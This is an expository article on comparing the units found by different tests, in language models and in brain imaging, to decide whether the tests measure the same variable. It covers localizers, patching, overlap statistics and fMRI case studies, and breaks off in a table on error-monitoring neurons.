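# Comparing the internal units behind different tests to see whether they measure the same variable

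## What it means to compare the units behind two tests

Psychologists, neuroscientists and people who evaluate language models usually sort tests by what the tests seem to be about, such as grammar, honesty or mistaken beliefs. But two tests may depend on different processes inside the network that answers them, even when they share a label or the same people or models pass and fail both. Tests that look unrelated may also depend on the same process.

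The older way to check whether two tests measure the same variable is to correlate their scores across many test-takers. When researchers can also record what happens inside the network, whether it is a brain or a language model, they can check more directly by tracing which parts of the network drive the answers on each test and seeing whether they are the same. If both tests depend on a single quantity inside the network, changing that quantity should change both scores, and evidence from one test is relevant to the other. If they depend on separate quantities, training a model on one test may not change its score on the other.

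### The terms, on one example

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word. A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys on the table", and the reverse after "The key on the table". The nearest noun is "table" in both cases, so the model can't choose the right verb from that noun alone. A *test* is a set of inputs with a way of scoring the answers, such as a list of these openings with a rule for scoring the choice of verb.

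To do well, the network has to represent whether the subject is singular or plural, and its choice of verb has to depend on that representation. The subject's grammatical number is then an *internal variable*, a quantity the network represents and uses to produce its answers. The two openings form a *contrast*, a pair of inputs that differ in the thing of interest and as little as possible otherwise. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) build their agreement test from such pairs, for example "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.

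A *unit* is the part of a network or brain that a study scores and counts. In a language model it may be a neuron (a single number that a layer computes), an attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) or a whole layer block. In a brain scan it is a voxel, a small cube of tissue. Most methods score units one at a time, but a variable can also be represented by a *direction*, a weighted pattern of activity over many units. For example, twice the activity of one neuron minus the activity of another might be high for every plural subject and low for every singular one, even if neither neuron's activity alone reliably separates the two.

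### From a contrast to a set of units

With these terms the comparison of two tests runs in five steps.

1. Build a contrast for each test.
2. Score every unit on each contrast.
3. Keep the top-scoring units for each test, at a stated cut-off such as the top 1%. These are the test's unit set.
4. Count the units that the two sets have in common, and set the count beside what chance would produce.
5. Disable the units found for one test and measure the damage to the other.

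*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies all five steps to 46 tests and six language models, and much of what follows uses its procedure as the standard case.

Every later step in the comparison depends on the contrast each test uses. A unit can score only if its activity differs between the two sides of the contrast, so the test can't detect what the sides share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Pairing that prompt with its Italian translation picks out the parts of the model that hold the language of the text, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark.

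The units found for a test depend on the contrast used to find them, which is easy to forget when comparing ready-made tests. In one of the logic tests of Han and colleagues, the two versions of an item have identical premises and differ only in whether the question reads "Which is right?" or "Which is wrong?". A neuron whose activity depends only on the premises scores zero there, although the model could not answer without the premises. Two studies that use the same test with different contrasts can therefore find different sets of units.

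### Response

The simplest score measures how differently a unit behaves on the two sides. Brain-imaging researchers devised this procedure, the *contrast localizer*, to find tissue that responds more to one kind of stimulus than to another, and it carries over to language models almost unchanged. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied it to seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena they took 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They recorded each unit's activity at the end of the sentence, dropped the sign, and computed a Welch t-statistic:

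t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The means are the unit's average activity in the two conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. The statistic is large when the difference between the means is large compared with the spread. The unit set consisted of the 1% of units with the highest values.

A high t-statistic shows that a unit responds to the contrast, but not that the model's answer depends on that unit. The difference between "key" and "keys" affects many units in a language model, including ones that track spelling, ones that track whether the text is about one object or several, and ones that matter for a pronoun two sentences later. All of these may respond strongly without influencing the choice between "is" and "are".

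### Influence

Researchers have to intervene on a unit to measure its influence on the answer. *Activation patching* replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures how the answer changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three runs of the network. In the agreement example, the researcher first runs the network on "The key on the table" and stores every unit's activity. The second run, on "The keys on the table", gives the margin, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The third run repeats the plural sentence with one unit set to its value from the singular sentence. If the margin falls, the choice of "are" depended on something that unit carried.

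One can also patch in the other direction, putting the plural value into the singular sentence to see whether the margin rises. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Breaking the right answer tests whether a unit is necessary to it, and restoring the right answer tests whether the unit is sufficient. Suppose a third unit becomes active only when two earlier units are both active, an AND gate. Restoring just one of the earlier units has no effect because the other is still wrong, so both look irrelevant, but breaking either one shows that it matters. With an OR gate, where one active input is enough, restoring either input shows that it matters, but breaking just one has no effect because the other still activates the third unit.

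Real models contain something like the OR gate. Some have backup attention heads that take over when another head fails, and in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A unit can therefore matter a lot and still score low. If one test has such a backup and another lacks it, their unit sets will differ for a reason that has little to do with which variable the tests use.

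Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit, and the language models in the study by Han and colleagues have more than a million neurons each. *Attribution patching* is the usual shortcut. It estimates the effect of every patch at once from the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as the unit's activity changes:

attribution score = (activity on original input − activity on alternative input) × gradient of the margin

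*AtP* (2024) reports that scoring all units on a pair of inputs takes two forward passes (ordinary runs) and one backward pass (the computation of gradients). The formula multiplies the difference in a unit's activity, which measures its response, by the gradient, which measures how much the answer depends on the unit, so a unit needs both to score well.

Three neurons with invented values show how far the two kinds of score can diverge.

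| Neuron | Activity after "keys" | Activity after "key" | Difference | Gradient (logits per unit of activity) | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

Suppose these are averages over 500 plural and 500 singular sentences, and each neuron has a standard deviation of 2 in both conditions. The t-statistics are then about 20 for A, 40 for B and 2.4 for C. A contrast localizer would rank B far above A and C, and would probably leave C out of the set. But B detects the plural while having almost no effect on the verb. Setting B to its singular value changes the margin by 0.01 logits, while doing the same to A or C changes it by about one logit.

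In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also take images. They ran two localizers, one for reasoning about other people's beliefs and one for arithmetic, and then set the top 1% of units to zero. On the whole, this hurt performance on the matching tests no more than zeroing random units or the units with the lowest activity. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did more damage than zeroing the top ones. On all three tests about beliefs, zeroing the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than zeroing those from the belief localizer.

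That counts against this localizer, though perhaps not against every localizer. The belief contrast compared ten stories with ten others, which is very little data for ranking the units of a model with billions of parameters. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 500 tightly matched pairs for each phenomenon and got a better result. Zeroing the top 1% of units reduced accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units, though the reduction ranged from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. A unit's response to a contrast is some evidence that it influences performance, but the strength of that evidence seems to depend on the contrast and the model.

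Hanna and colleagues raise a different objection to the method. Language models contain a few outlier neurons with up to 20 times the activity of their neighbours. Methods based on activity differences tend to select these neurons, and setting them to zero breaks the model whatever their role. The t-statistic partly guards against this because it divides the difference by the scatter. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran a control in which they randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and localized twice, on separate halves of the data. The two resulting sets shared 1.03% of their units, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance, so the method does not select outliers regardless of the contrast.

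### How far to trust the shortcut

Attribution patching has a weakness of its own. It assumes that the margin changes along a straight line as the activity changes, and networks are not linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a patch as the linear estimate plus a correction for curvature, plus a smaller remainder:

true effect ≈ gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

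Forcing neuron A from 3.0 to 0.5 changes it by −2.5, so the linear estimate of the change in the margin is 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1.0. With a curvature of 0.16, the correction is ½ × 0.16 × 6.25 = +0.5, so the margin falls by only 0.5 and the estimate is twice the actual change. Zhang and Wang propose the ratio of the two terms, here 0.5, as a reliability score. The estimate is sound when the ratio is near zero, but may even have the wrong sign when it is near one. They also find that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, downstream of the neuron, so inspecting the neuron itself does not reveal whether the estimate is reliable.

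How closely attribution patching's estimates match exact scores varies between studies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), one of the papers that established the method, reports a fairly weak fit between the two (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true effect. On GPT-2, an early language model, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components, which suggests that the estimates could be corrected with little extra compute by patching the few worst cases exactly. In a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between estimated and exact scores (r = 0.089).

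Comparing unit sets requires only a ranking, and Hanna and colleagues observe that the estimates rank a network's connections better than they measure them, which makes the problem less serious. Even so, the choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored attention heads and layer blocks with two gradient-based methods. The sets that the two methods found for the same test had a Jaccard index (defined below) of only 0.23, while the sets that one of the methods found for two different tests had an index of 0.56. Anyone who compares sets from two papers that used different scoring methods is therefore likely to learn about the methods. When a single method yields similar sets for two tests, some of the similarity may also come from a tendency of the method to rank certain units high whatever the input.

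### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose a network has N = 10,000 units. We select the top k = 100 units for each of two tests, and m = 40 units are in both sets.

The *shared fraction* is m/k, here 40/100 = 0.40. The *Jaccard index*, which some papers call intersection over union, divides the units in both sets by the units in either. The union has 2k − m = 160 members, so the index is m/(2k − m) = 40/160 = 0.25. Both describe the same two sets, and a reader who meets "40% overlap" in one study and "25% overlap" in another could easily think the first found more. For sets of equal size the conversion is

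shared fraction = 2J/(1 + J)

where J is the Jaccard index. An index of 0.05 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 0.10, and an index of 0.50 to about 0.67. The average Jaccard index that Han and colleagues report for tests from the same domain, 12.9%, amounts to a shared fraction of roughly 23%, and their 3.0% for tests from different domains to roughly 6%. (Roughly, because the relation is curved and these are averages over many pairs.)

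When the sets differ in size, the Jaccard index cannot reach 1. Hanna and colleagues search for the smallest set of connections that recovers most of a model's performance, so the size of the set varies from test to test. It is 0.71% of all connections for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for a test on the colours of objects. Even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger, the index would be only 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24. For such cases they also report recall, which divides the overlap by the size of one set instead of the union and shows whether one set contains the other.

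Each of the k units in the first set has a probability k/N of landing in a random second set, so two random sets share k²/N units on average. In the example, that is 100²/10,000 = 1 unit, give or take one, so an overlap of 40 is far above chance. As a share of the set, chance overlap is k/N, the same as the cut-off, so two random sets that each contain 1% of the units share 1% of their members on average. Kryvosheieva and colleagues state this same figure as 0.01% because they divide by all units in the model, so overlap percentages are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

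A loose cut-off can make an ordinary overlap look impressive. *SelectInfer* (2026), a study of how to run models on small devices, took the 40% most active neurons in each layer of a language model during question answering, summarization and translation, and found that any two of the three sets overlapped by 68% to 72%. Random sets of that size would overlap by 40%, so this is less than twice chance. The shared fraction in the worked example is only 40%, but that is forty times chance. *SelectInfer* also used no contrast, so a neuron that is highly active on all text would qualify for every set.

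A strict cut-off has the opposite problem, because chance becomes too easy to beat. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) keeps the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tests. The probability that a given neuron lands in all seven random sets is 0.005 to the seventh power, less than one in a quadrillion, so even one shared neuron counts as a finding. In two of the three models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared. But k²/N gives the chance overlap only if every unit is equally likely to be selected, and some units matter for almost any input while others lie in layers that contribute little to any answer. If both sets in the worked example came from the same 1,000 units in a few late layers, chance overlap would be 100²/1,000 = 10 units instead of one.

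Overlap with an unrelated test is therefore a better baseline than overlap between random sets. The overlap Han and colleagues report between tests from different domains is nearly sixty times what uniformly random sets would share, but they still describe the sets as largely distinct because tests from the same domain share about four times as much. It also helps to compare units layer by layer, because a single number for the whole network can hide differences between layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) studies networks that turn brain recordings into speech and compares the neurons that matter for different ways of speaking. Overlap was at or below chance in the convolutional layers, which process short stretches of the signal, and five to eight times chance in the recurrent layers, which carry information forward in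 time.

The overlap expected by chance is the floor for comparing two tests, and the *split-half overlap* is the ceiling. To find the ceiling, researchers divide the items of one test into two halves, find a unit set from each half, and measure the overlap between the two sets. Because both halves come from the same test, any shortfall from 100% comes from noise in the scores and variety among the items. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for all 67 phenomena and got overlaps between 63% and 95%.

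The interpretation of the 40 shared units depends heavily on the split-half overlap. If that overlap is 80% for each test, the overlap between the tests is only half as large, and a real difference remains to explain. If it is 45%, the two tests are almost as alike as two halves of one test, and the 60 unmatched units on each side are mostly noise. Half a test gives a noisier set of units than a whole one, so the maximum overlap to expect between two whole tests is somewhat higher than the split-half figure. Without that figure, a low overlap between tests is hard to interpret.

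### Ablation and cross-ablation

*Ablation* removes a unit's contribution, and the drop in the score shows how much the network relied on it. Researchers commonly set the unit's activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Zero is the crudest choice because units seldom have an activity of exactly zero in normal operation. Zeroing many at once can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the score may collapse for that reason. An average is less disruptive but can cause the same problem, while a value from another input is at least one that the unit actually takes.

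In *cross-ablation*, the researcher ablates the units found for one test and measures the damage on another. Han and colleagues ablate units by setting them to the values they have on the alternative input. For example, the researcher could take the neurons that scored highest on "The keys on the table" and give the model an item from a different grammar test, "Some customers know these", which calls for "men" rather than "man". While the model processes this item, the researcher sets those neurons to the values they have after "Some customers know this". If the model now prefers "man", the neurons that carry number for the verb also carry something that the choice of noun depends on.

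This form of the test has an advantage over zeroing because it disrupts only what the second test's contrast varies. It leaves a neuron unchanged if the neuron's activity is the same after "these" and "this", even if that neuron is important for other purposes. Zeroing disrupts everything the neuron does. Suppose a neuron carries grammatical number and, independently, whether the text is formal. Zeroing it may hurt performance on both a number test and a formality test, and the experimenter would see a shared unit even though the tests measure different variables.

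Removing any sizeable part of a network does some harm, so cross-ablation needs comparisons. The minimum is to ablate a random set of units of the same size. Li and Subramani also match the mix of component types, since removing a layer block does more damage than removing an attention head. They then compute a specificity gap, which is the damage to a test from ablating its own units minus the average damage from ablating the other tests' units. A gap near zero means that a test's own units are no more important to it than the other tests' units, however large the damage. Running the ablation in both directions is also useful. If ablating test A's units severely impairs performance on test B, but ablating B's units leaves performance on A intact, A may be one ingredient of B. A symmetric measure such as the Jaccard index cannot show this.

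Ablation shows that units are necessary. Keeping them and disabling the rest shows whether they are also sufficient. Hanna and colleagues study *circuits*, small subgraphs of a network meant to account for its behaviour on one task. They measure how well the circuit for one task performs another when everything outside the circuit runs on values from the wrong input, and call this *cross-task faithfulness*. Two circuits may share few connections and still perform each other's tasks well.

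### Two inferences

People who report such comparisons tend to infer that the tests measure one variable if the sets of units coincide, and two variables if the sets are disjoint. Both inferences are reasonable first guesses, but both can fail in several ways.

Two tests can depend on the same units without measuring the same variable. The shared units may be general machinery, such as the parts that read the prompt or produce the answer in the required format. They may be so coarse that one of them, such as a whole layer block, can contain several separate mechanisms. Single units may also carry several variables at once, as units in language models often do. Even if every unit in the set individually matters to both tests, the tests may depend on different directions over those units. For example, suppose two neurons have activities a and b, and one test depends on a + b while the other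 depends on a − b. Both neurons are in both sets, so the shared fraction is 100%, but the two variables can vary independently. Changing the activities from (2, 2) to (3, 1) leaves a + b at 4 and raises a − b from 0 to 2.

The units can also switch from one variable to another as the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of three facts about which points in a small graph are linked, and an instruction to report either the first fact or the second. In two models, they then altered the activity in an early layer so that the model reported the second fact while the written instruction still named the first. Attention heads that had responded mainly to the first fact now responded to the second. A comparison of unit sets would correctly list these heads as shared by the two tasks, but it would not show that they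 carry a different fact in each.

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured how the heads affect later parts of the network. In four models, changing the task altered the pattern of these effects more than it altered the pattern of effects on the answer. The difference was 30 degrees of rotation in one model and less than one degree in another. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a single late site accounts for nearly all of the effect on the answer, so that pattern can rotate only a little. Still, attribution scores measure only the effect on the answer, so two tests could have similar scores even if the units affect later parts of the network differently in each.

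Two tests can pick out different units even when they measure the same variable. The scores may be so noisy that repeating a single test gives a different set of units. The two contrasts may expose different stages of one process, such as the units that compute the number of the subject in one test and the units that apply it to the verb in the other. The network may hold several copies of the variable, or have backups that hide the main copy from one of the tests. The variable may also be spread thinly over thousands of units, so that a cut-off at the top 0.1% selects a different subset each time.

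Even items within a single test can have largely different units. Li and Subramani computed a set of neurons for each item, keeping the top 10%, and then looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of the items of the same test. In the median case, with one of their scoring methods, the recurring neurons made up 3.9% of an item's set. If different units always meant different variables, hardly any two addition problems would draw on the same variable. The corresponding figure was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and layer blocks.

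## Theory of mind, pain and error signals in the human brain

Coarse units are a bigger problem in brain imaging than in language models. The smallest unit in brain imaging is usually a voxel, which pools the signal from a very large number of neurons. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), that signal tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after neurons become active. More than once, researchers have proposed that two seemingly unrelated tasks share a process because both activated the same region, then had to reconsider when someone used smaller voxels or looked at the pattern of activity inside the region.

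### Reasoning about beliefs and redirecting attention

The right temporo-parietal junction is an area of cortex above and behind the right ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. It becomes more active when people read stories about what someone else is thinking. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's thoughts *theory of mind*, and they often study it by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about outdated photographs or maps. Both kinds of story involve something that misrepresents reality, but only the false-belief stories involve what someone thinks. An area in or near the same place also becomes more active when a target appears on one side of a screen after a cue has directed attention to the other. Damage there is the most common cause of left-sided neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice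 things on their left.

If the same tissue served both tasks, the tasks would probably share a step that isn't obvious from their instructions. Mitchell reported evidence that it does in *Activity in right temporo-parietal junction is not selective for theory-of-mind* (2008), the first study to compare the two tasks directly in the same people. In group-averaged maps, the two areas overlapped substantially. The region that responded to beliefs also responded more to targets in unexpected places than in expected ones.

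Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger scanner in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (2009). Their voxels measured 1.6 × 1.6 × 2.4 mm, about a fourteenth of the volume of Mitchell's 3.75 × 3.75 × 6 mm voxels. Twenty-one adults read 12 stories about beliefs and 12 about photographs, drawings or maps. In alternating runs, they watched an arrow point to one of two boxes and pressed a button when an asterisk appeared in either. The asterisk appeared in the box the arrow pointed to on 44% of trials, in the other box on 16%, and not at all on the rest. People took an average of 408 milliseconds to respond when the arrow was right and 445 when it was wrong.

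Both contrasts produced a detectable region in 11 of the 21 people. For each of these 11, Scholz and colleagues divided the number of voxels active in both tasks by the number active in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, averaged 3% and ranged from 0 to 10%.

That figure is low partly because the regions differed in size. The belief region averaged 268 voxels and the attention region 52, so the index would have been only about 19% even if the attention region had lain entirely inside the belief region. For regions of these sizes, 3% means roughly nine shared voxels, nearly a fifth of the attention region. Two such regions placed at random in the volume that Scholz and colleagues searched would share about four voxels, or somewhat more if they were placed only in the cortex inside it. But the difference in size does not fully explain the low overlap. When Scholz and colleagues adjusted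 the thresholds in the group maps until the regions had 82 and 72 voxels, the overlap was 5%, and the maximum possible was 88%.

Scholz and colleagues don't report split-half overlap for either task, so we don't know how much overlap to expect when the same task is measured twice. The attention contrast produced a detectable region in only 12 people, so two halves of the attention task might not have overlapped much either. The distance between the peaks is better evidence because it depends less on thresholds and on the strength of each effect. In the 11 people with both regions, the strongest response to attention was on average 9 mm higher in the brain than the strongest response to beliefs. Resampling the group data 150 times gave a 99.9% confidence interval of 6 to 10 mm for the mean difference. A difference of this size is about two of Mitchell's voxels, so his scans could hardly have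 separated the regions.

Older data show a similar gap. In Mitchell's averages of peaks from earlier papers, the attention region was 7 mm above the belief region. Decety and Lamm found a gap of 10 mm in a meta-analysis of 70 studies, but considered it small enough to be consistent with a single region.

### How averaging produces overlap

Brains differ in shape, and software aligns them imperfectly to a standard template. Suppose that in each of four people the attention region lies directly above the belief region, with the border at heights of 32, 34, 38 and 40 mm. A voxel at 36 mm is then in the attention region of the first two people and the belief region of the other two. The average over the four people shows a response to both tasks at 36 mm, although none of them has tissue that responds to both.

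A large voxel that straddles the border has the same effect within a single brain. Smoothing, a routine step that blurs each map to reduce noise, does too, and neighbouring patches of cortex may also share blood vessels. Scholz and colleagues point out that all of these bias fMRI towards finding overlap that isn't there. In their own data, though, averaging over people made little difference to the overlap, which was 2% in the group map and 3% in individuals. They attribute the difference between their result and Mitchell's mostly to voxel size.

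Scholz and colleagues replicated one of Mitchell's findings. The average signal over the whole belief region was higher for unexpected targets than for expected ones, and the average over the attention region was higher for belief stories than for photograph stories. The same scans therefore suggest a shared region if one averages the signal and two separate regions if one counts voxels. A few voxels that respond to both tasks, or some signal spilling over from a neighboring region, can raise the average of a whole region.

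To compare the individual voxels within each region, they used a *cross-voxel correlation*, which correlates the voxels' t-values for one contrast with their t-values for the other. If the same neurons drive both responses, the voxels that respond most to one contrast should also respond most to the other. For example, suppose four voxels have t-values of 7, 6, 3 and 2 for beliefs. If their t-values for attention are 6, 5, 2 and 1, the correlation is +1. If they are 1, 2, 5 and 6, it is −1, even though the region's average for attention is 3.5 in both cases. Scholz and colleagues found an r² of 0.03 in the belief region and 0.01 in the attention region, so a voxel's response to one task predicted almost nothing about its response to the other.

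A correlation near zero can also come from noise. Choosing voxels that respond strongly to one contrast makes this problem worse, because it leaves little variation in that response to correlate with anything. Geers, Pesenti and colleagues (2021), in *Role of the fronto-parietal cortex in prospective action judgments*, included comparisons that help with both problems. They scanned 32 people and excluded two because of image problems. In separate runs, participants judged whether they could grasp a rectangle between thumb and index finger, imagined grasping everyday objects, or judged whether a rectangle was longer than a standard. Geers and colleagues correlated voxel responses between tasks, and also between two halves of the same task to find the highest correlation they could expect given the noise. They also correlated responses to the simple reference tasks with each other. A high correlation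 between those would have suggested that something general, such as attention or a scanner artefact, was producing the result.

In this experiment, some brain areas were active both when people judged whether they could grasp an object and when they imagined grasping it. The same areas were also active when people judged the object's length, which requires no thought of grasping. Geers and colleagues conclude that these areas help to estimate the object's size. With only the first two tasks, they could easily have mistaken the shared areas for evidence of a popular theory that people decide whether they can grasp something by mentally simulating the movement.

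Geers and colleagues also found that fMRI can miss a brain region's involvement in a task. In a second experiment, on nine people, they sent magnetic pulses into the motor cortex and measured the twitches in hand muscles, which show how excitable the pathway to each muscle is. During the graspability judgments, excitability rose selectively in the muscles of the thumb and index finger, although the scans had shown no motor cortex activity common to the judgments and imagined grasping. They suggest that the motor system provides information about how wide the grip can open, without simulating the grasp itself.

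### Physical pain and social rejection

People describe rejection in terms of physical injury, and an influential theory holds that the brain reuses its pain system for social loss. *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (Kross, Berman and colleagues, 2011) reports brain scans of people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up, taken while they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected. Earlier studies had found overlap between rejection and physical pain in areas associated with the unpleasantness of pain. This study also found overlap in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which support the bodily sensation of pain.

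Three years later, Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) reached a different conclusion in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, using an enlarged version of the same data set. Kross and the neuroscientist Tor Wager worked on both papers. Sixty people saw photographs of their former partner and of a friend, and received painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm at temperatures adjusted to each person. They rated the painful heat and the photographs of their former partner as about equally unpleasant. In a standard analysis of average activity, painful heat (compared with warmth) and the former partner (compared with the friend) again activated the same regions, including the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and the anterior insula (a fold beneath the side of the brain).

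Woo and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognize each experience from the pattern of activity over many voxels, and tested each classifier on the other experience. The pain analysis used the 59 people with complete data.

1. Make four activity maps for each person, one each for heat, warmth, former partner and friend.
2. Set one person aside. Using everyone else's maps, find a weight for each voxel such that the weighted sum of activity is higher for heat than for the other three conditions.
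3. Compute the weighted sum for the heat map and the warmth map of the person set aside. The classifier is right if the heat map scores higher.
4. Keep the weights as they are and compute the sums for that person's former-partner and friend maps. If the classifier has learned something that pain and rejection share, the former-partner map should score higher.
5. Repeat with each person set aside in turn, and compare the accuracy in steps 3 and 4 with the 50% expected from guessing.

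The weights are a direction in the sense introduced earlier. With two voxels and weights of 1 and −1, a heat map with activities of 5 and 2 scores 3, and a warmth map with activities of 1 and 1 scores 0. If the map for the former partner has activities of 3 and 3 and the map for the friend has activities of 1 and 1, both score 0 and the classifier can only guess. Yet a contrast localizer might well select both voxels for both tests, because each voxel is more active for heat than for warmth and for the former partner than for the friend.

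| Comparison | Pain classifier | Rejection classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Heat or warmth | 92% | 59% |
| Former partner or friend | 59% | 80% |
| Heat or former partner | 100% | 88% |

The classifier was right for about 35 of the 59 people (59%), which is not significantly better than guessing. The confidence interval runs from 47% to 72%, so weak transfer remains possible.

Woo and colleagues also trained these classifiers in a way that made transfer less likely. Suppose heat and rejection both raise some shared quantity, such as general distress. A classifier trained to distinguish heat from a former partner's photograph learns to ignore distress, because distress is high in both. The researchers chose this training to find patterns specific to each experience. It shows that such patterns exist, but it is a poor test of whether the experiences also have something in common.

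Their search through spheres of 6 mm radius is more informative about that. They trained each classifier only against its own control condition, heat against warmth or former partner against friend, so training did not penalize the use of a shared signal. In the dorsal anterior cingulate, the anterior insula and the somatosensory areas, classifiers recognized the experience they were trained on but not the other one. In the part of the cingulate where the separation was clear, accuracy was 85% for pain and 71% for rejection, but about 50% when each classifier was tested on the other experience. Woo and colleagues had picked that part because of the separation, so these figures illustrate the finding and don't add independent support. The patterns for pain and rejection were also uncorrelated across voxels within each of the core pain regions.

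Classifiers did transfer in several other regions, including the striatum, the posterior cingulate and the right temporo-parietal junction, none of which is a primary pain region. Woo and colleagues suggest that pain and rejection may share processes related to memory, context, social inference or emotion regulation.

A single quantity, such as how strongly heat or a photograph grabs attention, can't explain both the pain pattern and the rejection pattern. Woo and colleagues argue this using a criterion they call separate modifiability. The pain pattern responds to heat but not to rejection, so if both patterns tracked the same quantity, heat would have to raise it more than rejection does. But the rejection pattern responds to rejection and not to heat, which would require the opposite. The patterns may still include activity related to attention or to preparing a response.

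Woo and colleagues say they changed their view because they analysed the data at a different level, not because they added 20 participants. They also note that reliably different fMRI patterns imply different neuronal activity, but that two tasks with similar patterns may still use different neurons, because fMRI blurs the activity of neighbouring neurons.

Later studies have found some transfer. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared several known brain patterns with the brain activity of 165 people during bodily pain. The average correlation was 0.074 with an established pain pattern and 0.017 with a pattern for social rejection, which was still reliably above zero.

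A similar dispute concerns feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain. According to *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, most neuroscientists believed for years that the two are closely connected because they activate the same regions. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) found in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that the two have separable patterns. But *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* reports that, in part of the right insula, a classifier trained on brain activity during felt pain also detected when people saw pictures of hands in pain, and a classifier trained on activity during the pictures detected felt pain. The felt pain came from heat on the hand, and in the separate picture task people had to say whether each hand was a left or a right hand.

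The choice of training data probably accounts for some of the disagreement. A classifier trained to tell two conditions apart tends to find what differs between them, while one trained on both together tends to find what they share, and the same brain could easily contain both kinds of pattern. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific* looked for what the brain's responses to pained facial expressions and to painful stimulation of someone's body have in common. It reports a shared pattern, most consistently in the middle of the insula, that did not respond to upsetting pictures without pain. A classifier trained on both kinds of picture also distinguished levels of heat pain in data from an earlier study.

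*Words hurt*, a study of pain from physical stimuli and from words, still describes physical and social pain as partly sharing the same neural substrate, which is the older view of rejection. Most of the studies it draws on used Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players gradually stop throwing the ball to the participant. Woo and colleagues suggest Cyberball as a useful comparison because it excludes people during the experiment, while a photograph evokes a past rejection. Their result may not hold for every kind of rejection, but studies that report only overlapping average activity are weak evidence against it.

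### Single neurons in two conflict tasks

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start. The electrodes can also record individual neurons while these patients do tasks in hospital. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, change their firing within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, before any feedback arrives. Fu, Sajad and colleagues review these recordings in *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*.

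In *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022), Fu, Beam and colleagues recorded such neurons while patients did two tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word, such as "red" printed in green, and the habit of reading interferes. In the multi-source interference task, they see three digits and report the one that differs from the other two. With "3 1 1" the answer is 3, but people are pushed towards answering 1 both because the 3 is in the first position and because the other digits are 1s.

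The researchers looked for neurons whose firing reflected an error, a conflict between possible answers, or how likely a conflict was. Some neurons carried one of these signals in only one task, others carried it in both, and the two types were intermixed. Fu told Caltech's *To err is human* that the patterns of activity after errors in the two tasks looked very similar, even though the mistakes had different causes. The population as a whole still carried information about which task the person was doing.

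Three neurons with invented values show how both can be true.

| | Extra spikes after a Stroop error | Extra spikes after a digit error |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 0 | 4 |
| A + B + C | 8 | 8 |
| B − C | 4 | −4 |

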